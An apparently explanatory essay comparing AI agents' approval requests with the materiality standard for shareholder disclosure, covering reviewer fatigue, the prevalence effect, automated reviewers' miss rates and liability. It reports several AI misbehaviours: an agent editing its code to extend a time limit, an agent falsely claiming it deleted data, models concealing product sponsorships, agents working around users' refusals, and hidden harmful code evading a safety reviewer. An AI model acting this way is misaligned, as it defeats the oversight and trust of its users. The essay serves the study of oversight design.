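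Picking out three of the ten harmful actions is hard. A rule that chose 40 of the 1,000 actions at random would include only 0.4 harmful ones on average. Automated reviewers do much better against some dangers. Anthropic's auto mode missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks after the company strengthened it with the help of Apollo Research, an AI safety company. If auto mode sent everything it flagged to the user, *s* would be 93% for attacks of this kind. But when Wu, Chen and colleagues hid harmful code in ordinary tools and ran auto mode with other companies' models, it prevented only about one in eight of the harmful outcomes. An *s* of 12% is well below break-even, although a user who saw the same innocent-looking commands might not have caught them either.

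The calculation also treats all harmful actions as equal. The two that the "would" rule leaves out might be a misnamed file and a needless email, which do very little damage. But if one of them wipes a customer database, the rule may let through most of the damage even though it shows the user eight of the ten harmful actions. It would be better to define *s* as a share of the total damage. A rule that sorts by importance should then score higher than it does by count, provided it recognises the worst actions.

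### A simulated reviewer who tires

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated how the number of approval requests affects safety. Turan labelled 125 actions by hand as safe, needing approval or forbidden. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and actions above a cut-off went to a simulated reviewer. This reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%.

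When the reviewer began to tire after 25 requests, sending all 125 actions for approval let through 57% of the dangerous ones. Sending 64% of the actions let through 42%, the best possible result. When the reviewer began to tire after 50 requests, sending 72% worked best. When Turan instead assumed that the reviewer never made mistakes, the cheapest policy was to send almost everything.

Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it, so the simulation can't show that real people behave this way. The mix of actions was also unusual, because 83 of the 125 needed approval or were forbidden. With so few harmless requests to remove, even the best policy sent most actions to the reviewer. In ordinary work, where nearly all actions are harmless, the best policy would probably send a much smaller share.

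A rule's *s* also depends on whose idea of harm is used to label the actions. When Turan had a language model label the same actions in the role of three different reviewers, the cautious one considered 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one 87. A rule that works for one user may therefore hide too much from another.

### Rare dangers are easier to miss

Requests are also harmful less often under the "might" rule (1.7%) than under the "would" rule that sorts well (20%). This matters because people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Unlike fatigue, this effect depends on the proportion of requests that are harmful, not on how many came before.

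*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes experiments in which untrained people looked for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed significantly more of the tools, and raised fewer false alarms, when 2% of the images contained one than when 50% did. Wolfe and co-authors then tested radiologists with 100 breast-screening cases, half of which showed cancer. The radiologists read the cases once as a set and once mixed into the hospital's normal work over many months, where only three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer. They missed about 30% of the cancers during normal work, more than twice the rate when they read the cases as a set.

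*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) later confirmed the effect by combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to say there was no target, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. The shift was larger when the difference in prevalence was larger. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be exaggerated, though Caruso and colleagues think differences between the tasks more likely explain this pattern.

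If the same is true of approval requests, a user who almost never sees a harmful one will need stronger evidence before refusing, even if they know what a dangerous command looks like. Teaching people to recognise dangerous commands would then help less than removing harmless requests. The 17% in the worked example may also be too low for the "would" rule, because each of Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command among many harmless ones.

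The explanation may be boredom. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times, and asked after a quarter of the searches whether they had been thinking about something else. People whose searches contained a T 10% of the time missed it more often than people whose searches contained one 50% of the time. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference.

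Haste is another possible cause. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people answer faster when targets are rare, and that misses are easily reduced, as the title suggests, by letting people correct their answers. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 that people often miss some types of rare target even when they can correct their answers. For an agent, this remedy would resemble Yan's suggestion of allowing a few seconds to cancel an action.

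It is uncertain how strong the effect would be for approval requests, partly because working out what a command does is a different task from looking for a shape in a picture. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each answer whether they had been right, and they cite studies in which the effect disappeared without this feedback. Dewis and colleagues, however, found the effect without giving feedback. An agent's user often gets no clear feedback, although 500 approvals without a disaster are feedback of a sort. Most experiments have also compared prevalence of 2% to 5% with about 50%, so they don't show how much difference a rise from 1.7% to 20% would make.

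Even a high overall proportion of harmful requests may not be enough for users to catch the rare kinds. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If 20% of the requests a user sees are harmful, the user may therefore get good at noticing risky deletions, which come up every day, and still miss the one request in a thousand that sends a password to a stranger.

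A user who expects more harm will also refuse a larger share of harmless requests, but there are fewer of them to refuse. Suppose the user refuses 1% of the 590 harmless requests under the "might" rule and 10% of the 32 under the "would" rule. That is about six wrong refusals under the "might" rule and three under the "would" rule.

### Raising the catch rate without raising the threshold

The prevalence effect also suggests a way to improve the catch rate without changing the threshold. Wolfe reports that most attempts to reduce the effect failed, but that people did better after a short practice session with frequent targets and full feedback. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tried something similar on a platform where people classify medical images. Of the images that needed labels, 20% showed a cancerous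 blood cell. The researchers mixed in test images with known answers and told people after each one whether they had been right. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the test images showed one than when 20% did.

An agent's maker could likewise plant harmless imitations of dangerous requests and tell users immediately when they approve one. If this raised the catch rate under the "might" rule from 5% to 10%, the "would" rule would have to include six of the ten harmful actions, instead of three, to catch more of them. But the imitations would be extra requests, and users who already resent the real ones might turn off both.

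Safer agents make harmful requests harder to catch. If better training halves the number of harmful actions but the agent still asks 600 times, fewer than 1% of the requests are harmful, and the user will probably miss a larger share of the harmful ones. Total harm may still fall, but the user does less to prevent it. Removing harmless requests raises the proportion that are harmful, but it may not restore attention immediately. The decline that Yu and colleagues found among reviewers of agents' code developed over months, and such a habit could outlast the requests that caused it.

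### The cost of asking and of finding out late

So far the calculation has ignored the user's time. *When Should Users Check?* concentrates on time, using a mathematical model of when an agent should pause so that the user can check its work. The researchers first watched eight people supervise agents. Typically, a participant looked at the result, searched the agent's steps for the first mistake, explained how to fix it, and waited while the agent redid the work from that point. For each possible check, the model therefore adds up

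time to check + chance of a mistake since the last check × (time to find it + time to redo the work)

The time needed to explain the fix doesn't affect the best schedule, because the user has to explain it no matter when the mistake is found. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the set of checks with the lowest expected total time.

Suppose an agent takes 10 steps of 10 seconds each and makes a mistake in the second step. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps, which takes 90 seconds. If the user also checks after the fifth step, the agent has to redo four, which takes 40 seconds. If the mistake is in the ninth step, the agent has to redo two steps either way, so the earlier check saves no rework.

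In the experiment with 48 people, participants supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. The model's checks reduced the time taken by 13.5% on average, but the effect depended heavily on when the agent went wrong. The checks reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, and increased it by 4.5% when it came late.

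These results favour early checks, but they don't show that asking less is better, because the participants never tried checking every step. The model also assumes that a check always reveals a mistake. Yet the eight participants in the first study missed an error in 5 of 40 trials, even though they knew they were looking for errors. If users catch only 17% of mistakes, each check takes as much time as before but saves far less rework.

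The high threshold can be the better choice even when it catches less harm, because it saves the user time. In the worked example, the version of the "would" rule that sorts badly stops 0.16 fewer harmful actions than the "might" rule but spares the user 560 requests. At five seconds each, that saves about 47 minutes. The "might" rule is then worth using only if a harmful action loses the user more than about five hours on average. A botched spreadsheet may not take that much time to fix, but a deleted database or a leaked password easily could. A sensible rule would therefore ask about irreversible actions even when they are unlikely to be harmful, and let the agent proceed with actions the user can undo.

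### The same calculation for a shareholder

For a shareholder reading a proxy statement, *s* is the share of important facts that the company still includes under the "would" standard. The catch rate is the chance that the shareholder notices an important fact and gives it proper weight. The "would" standard helps if the shorter document raises that chance enough to outweigh the loss of the important facts it leaves out.

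If managers applied the standard perfectly, *s* would be 1, because they would leave out only immaterial facts. Any improvement in attention would then be enough. In practice, managers make mistakes, and some would prefer to leave out important facts, such as the chief executive's new job. The Court's argument therefore depends on how many important facts companies omit when they have more freedom to leave things out.

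None of the studies of annual reports by You and Zhang, Miller and D'Adduzio measured how often a shareholder notices an important fact in an 80-page proxy statement compared with a 40-page one, or what share of important facts a company omits under each standard. They also didn't measure how much shorter a proxy statement becomes when "would" replaces "might" in the standard, which matters because the catch rate won't change if managers keep writing the same 80 pages.

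Voting also changes the calculation, because one attentive shareholder can't stop a merger. Suppose three shareholders with equal holdings read the document independently and vote no only if they notice the promised job. If each has a 17% chance of noticing it, the chance that at least two do is 7.7%. If each has a 5% chance, it is 0.7%. The break-even value of *s* falls from 29% when one person decides to 9% in this vote, so better attention is worth more in a vote.

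But with thousands of such shareholders, a majority would almost never notice the job under either standard. Epping and colleagues observed the same problem when students classified blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, and majority votes among seven students missed even more. A shorter proxy statement would change the result of a large vote only if people who noticed the job cast less than half the votes with the longer statement and more than half with the shorter one.

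But many shareholders don't decide alone. If they follow an adviser who reads every page with equal care, the adviser's catch rate is the same for both documents, and the shareholders are better off with the longer one.

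## How far does the comparison between shareholders and agent users hold?

Shareholders can follow an adviser who has read the whole proxy statement, but an AI agent's user usually has nobody else to read the agent's approval requests. Differences like this need checking because the comparison is an argument, not a research finding. No published work appears to apply the avalanche passage from *TSC* to agents' requests for approval.

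Some legal scholars have come close to making this comparison. Kolt asks how an agent's duty to report material facts would apply to AI agents. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) discusses Operator, an OpenAI agent meant to ask before any significant or irreversible action, and warns that an agent that asks for confirmation of everything may frustrate its users.

*Board Overload* (2026) makes much the same argument as the Court, but about company directors. It draws on interviews with board members and on research into decision-making, and concludes that even diligent directors rely on mental shortcuts when they are overloaded. It therefore argues that courts should set high materiality thresholds when they interpret directors' oversight duties. Directors resemble agents' users more closely than shareholders do, because directors face a steady stream of decisions. But interviews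 can't show how many bad decisions the overload caused.

### What the two groups share

In both cases, an extra item is easy to send but takes up some of the reader's limited attention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the economic theory of rational inattention to explain why people ignore privacy notices. According to the theory, sensible people direct their attention where it is likely to do the most good, so they have little reason to read a long notice about an unlikely harm. The same reasoning could apply to a proxy statement full of trivia, or to the fiftieth request to run harmless tests. If so, telling people to be more careful won't help much, but removing items that aren't worth reading should.

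The theory also suggests that removing trivia will help users more than it helps small shareholders. Someone with 200 shares, as Northway had, can almost never change the result of a vote, so they have little reason to read the document even if every page matters. But a user's answer usually decides whether the agent's action goes ahead.

Companies can be penalized for failing to disclose information, and agents for failing to request approval, but the penalty is much less certain for agents. The comparison between companies and agents is therefore looser than the one between shareholders and users.

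### Where users have it harder

A shareholder can skip a page of trivia and still vote sensibly, but even a trivial approval request holds up the agent until the user answers, and the quickest answer is yes. This strengthens the case for a higher threshold for agents' requests than for shareholder disclosure. One advantage of approval requests is that each appears on its own, so an important one can't be buried in a footnote. But most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command that was shown to them directly.

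Shareholders also vote on a merger once, whereas agents' users make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day, according to Anthropic. Fatigue and habit can therefore build up among users. But a user who regrets an approval can tighten the agent's rules the next day, while shareholders can't easily undo a merger. Repeated decisions make it safer to experiment with a threshold, at least where the mistakes are small.

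Shareholders can rely on other people to read for them more than agents' users can. Sandy Peters, who heads financial reporting policy at the CFA Institute, argues that page counts are largely irrelevant because investors get company filings through data providers and use AI tools to find what has changed since last year. If Peters is right, the avalanche argument is weaker for investors than for agents' users, even though the Court made it about shareholders.

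But software that reads filings can be misled. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* describes a University of Chicago class in which students try to get a more favourable response from a language model by rearranging the sections of company disclosures, though they aren't allowed to rewrite the content. An agent could similarly describe an action in a way that appeals to an automated reviewer, which is why Anthropic's reviewer doesn't see the agent's explanations.

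A filing also stays searchable for years, so a footnote that nobody needed for the vote may help a later investor or a court. An answered request has no such use unless the software keeps a record of it. Software can record every action whether or not the agent asked about it, which is another reason for agents to ask less.

The record has to come from the software around the agent, since the agent's own account may be wrong. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) describes an agent that assured a researcher it had deleted certain names from its memory. It had removed them from a file, but they were still in the session text it was working from.

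### Acting first and reporting later

A company can't complete a merger and then ask its shareholders to vote on it, but an agent can act first and report later whenever the user can undo the action. Its maker therefore doesn't have to choose between asking for approval and staying silent, and the argument against asking too often doesn't apply to telling users afterward what the agent did.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) studies this kind of review in a computational biology laboratory, where the team gives agents ordinary research tasks and then examines the results and logs. Sometimes an agent seemed to have completed a task, but closer inspection revealed a shortcut or misaligned data. A request for approval to run the analysis would probably not have exposed either problem, because the command could look normal.

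Later review can't undo a password leak, though, and somebody still has to do the reviewing. An average coding session has about 110 actions, so a complete log could itself become an avalanche of trivial information. The user needs a short report of the important changes and a full log they can search. When an action does need approval, Salerno and colleagues suggest that the request show whether the user could reverse it.

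Refusals also have different effects. Shareholders who vote down a merger stop it, but when a user refuses one command, the agent may try another way to reach the same result. Salerno and colleagues point out that this is welcome if the agent finds a way to finish the job without sensitive information. It feels like overreach if the user objected to the aim itself. Passi and Singh give the example of Sakana AI's "AI Scientist", a system for automating research. When its experiments exceeded a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

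If an agent treats refusals as obstacles to get around, the user's answers are less useful, however carefully the user reads each request. Changing the threshold for asking approval won't fix this. Either the agent needs a limit it can't get around, or the user needs a way to say what a refusal covers.

### Who takes the blame?

An approval can shift blame from the agent's maker to the user. Suppose an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying data worth $10,000, an expected loss of $10. Suppose the maker pays for the loss if the agent acts without asking, but the user bears it after approving the action. Asking then saves the maker $10 on average. If users refuse 17% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, the request prevents $1.70 of the expected loss. The other $8.30 moves from the maker to the user.

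A maker under such a rule would ask about nearly everything, much as a bank facing heavy fines reports every transfer. If the maker still had to pay after the user approved, asking would save it only the $1.70, and it would have little reason to ask when users were unlikely to catch the problem. Today, users often bear the loss whether or not they approved the action, so makers probably have less incentive to ask than in the example.

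Passi and Singh think users already carry too much of the blame. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's agent mode, it told users "you're always in control", on the grounds that the agent would ask before taking consequential actions. Passi and Singh reply that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done. They warn that users may become "moral crumple zones", people better placed to absorb blame than to prevent harm.

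*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls it a "legal fiction" to treat consent to the use of personal data as informed merely because the person saw a compliant notice. A user's yes to an agent's fiftieth approval request is similarly poor evidence that the user accepted the risk.

### Who enforces the threshold?

The Court could raise the threshold for disclosure in 1976 without letting companies hide important facts, because shareholders could still sue over them. That threshold is now well established. Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* quotes John White, a former head of the SEC division that reviews company filings, as saying in 2024 that the Court's definitions had "stood the test of time". Agents have no settled equivalent. If an agent's maker adopts a "would" rule and the agent doesn't mention something important, the user may have no clear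 way to hold anyone responsible.

This difference weakens the comparison most. Under the Court's rule, companies could disclose less but faced a penalty for omitting anything important. A higher threshold for agents' approval requests would reduce the number of requests without adding such a penalty.

Cheong and colleagues explain why the penalty is hard to copy. Human agents obey the law partly because they could lose money, reputation or freedom, but an AI agent has none of these to lose. Suing the companies behind it is difficult because different companies may have trained the model, built the product and run it, and an injured user may not be able to prove whose decision caused the harm. Kolt adds that a duty to report what an agent "knows" or "should know" is difficult to apply, because researchers can't yet reliably establish what an AI system knows.

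Legislators could make lawsuits easier to win. Cheong and colleagues suggest strict liability for certain kinds of harm, so the user wouldn't have to prove fault. They also suggest that a company that holds the relevant evidence should have to show that it was not responsible. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive combines similar ideas for defective products. But neither proposal settles when an agent should have asked for approval.

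Enforcement matters most when someone has a reason to stay silent, like the chief executive who has been promised a job by the buyer in a merger. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 study of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. An agent could ask permission for every purchase and still not mention that a product is sponsored. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* says that developers currently have no obligation or standard way to disclose such conflicts of interest, and proposes a duty of loyalty for agents that serve consumers.

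### Who gains from saying less?

The avalanche argument suits managers who would rather disclose less. At a congressional hearing in February 2026, SEC chair Paul Atkins presented the energy company Entergy's 1,000-page annual report to show how heavy the disclosure burden had become. Congressman Bill Foster replied that machines could analyse such a document in minutes. Peters asks whether the SEC has consulted investors about "disclosure overload" or is mainly repeating companies' concerns.

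Atkins also said that companies spend $2.7 billion a year on filing annual reports. Peters objects that this is only about 0.002% of the value of US capital markets. Comparing a yearly cost with the markets' total value does little to show whether the reports are worth what companies spend on them. Still, Atkins's figure measures a cost to companies and doesn't show that any investor made a worse decision.

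Companies that sell AI agents have a similar interest. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes than those who don't, though this may be because the busiest programmers adopted it first. In October, it announced that auto mode would become the default on several plans in most of its Claude apps, not just in its coding agent. Cursor, which sells another coding agent, made its automated reviewer the default for new users. In Cursor's announcement, *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak argue that asking too often "creates its own safety problem".

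The overload argument may be true even though it is convenient for the company making it, and Anthropic's experiment gives it some support. But it is reasonable to ask for evidence that the company is sincere, and one sign is what it removes. A company that really fears overload should cut the warehouse's address and make the news of the chief executive's new job easier to find. If it cuts that news as well, it is using readers' limited attention as an excuse. In *Basic*, the Court refused to let a company withhold important news on the ground that investors couldn't handle it.

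Another sign is whether the company publishes its mistakes. Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and that only about 7% of chats involve an interruption. They tested it on 6,122 labelled examples from internal work, along with invented dangerous cases, but don't say how many dangerous actions it missed. Fewer interruptions don't show that the reviewer catches dangerous actions. Anthropic publishes its reviewer's failures, including the 11% of planted dangerous commands it allowed, so outsiders have some evidence to judge it by.

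A company could also back its claim by compensating users for harm from actions the agent took without asking. It would then have a reason to raise the threshold for asking only where it could tell dangerous actions from harmless ones. The company would also have to remain partly responsible for actions users approved, or it could avoid paying by having the agent ask about everything.

Outside checks would make these promises easier to trust. Passi and Singh want organisations that use agents to require access to the relevant records and an independent review after an incident. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an outside body certify how independently an agent behaves. Such a certificate would help buyers compare products, but it wouldn't show whether an agent rarely asks for approval because it separates important decisions from trivial ones well or because it ignores risks.

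### Fewer requests, or more help for the user?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the design of agents itself makes people worse at supervising them. As the agent does more of the work, users get less practice and lose track of what is happening, so they are badly prepared to notice when something goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators become less ready to take over as machines do more.

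Mitchell and colleagues also describe a risk that training could make the problem worse, though they don't show that this has happened. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of good work, a tired user's careless approval counts as much as a careful one. Training may then favour confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to approve without thought.

Their remedies place duties on the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them. A developer could have users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or ask them at an important moment what evidence would change their mind. An employer could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly work without AI. It could also drop targets that reward quantity of output, and choose reviewers who don't benefit from approving requests.

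The opposing view is that people should get fewer requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying that rules requiring approval of every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The researchers would rather focus on whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and step in.

The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Mitchell and colleagues also want to save users' attention for decisions that need human judgement. They support limits within which the agent can work freely, automatic checks, and batched reviews of related changes. But they disagree with the simpler view about what happens to a user who rarely has to decide anything. That user might be fresher but less able to recognise a bad request.

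This could change the result of the earlier calculation, in which an agent takes ten harmful actions. A "would" rule that shows the user eight of them stops more harm than a "might" rule with a 5% catch rate, provided the user catches more than 6.25% of those eight. A user who starts by catching 17% could lose enough skill over the following year to erase that advantage.

Sending more requests wouldn't preserve the skill either, because clicking yes 600 times gives users little practice in judging code. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend working without AI from time to time. Their evidence that skills decline comes largely from users' own reports and research on automation and AI use in general. Their position paper doesn't test whether breaks from AI or extra questions would help people catch more of the dangerous requests.

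Browser warnings show that the two approaches can work together. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, so many people ignored early warnings about unsafe websites that some experts wanted to abolish the warnings. Researchers instead simplified the language, reduced the number of warnings and made the safe choice automatic, and people responded much better. Because researchers made these changes together, this history doesn't show how much reducing the number of warnings would have achieved alone.

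More support also has drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too much on AI. They suggest planting known errors in an agent's work and giving reviewers who miss them a break or more training. A seller who claims that fewer requests make people more attentive could also test this by planting errors before and after reducing the requests. But an employer could use the same results to discipline workers. And a person using an agent alone at home has no employer to arrange breaks or a second reviewer, so any help has to come from the product.
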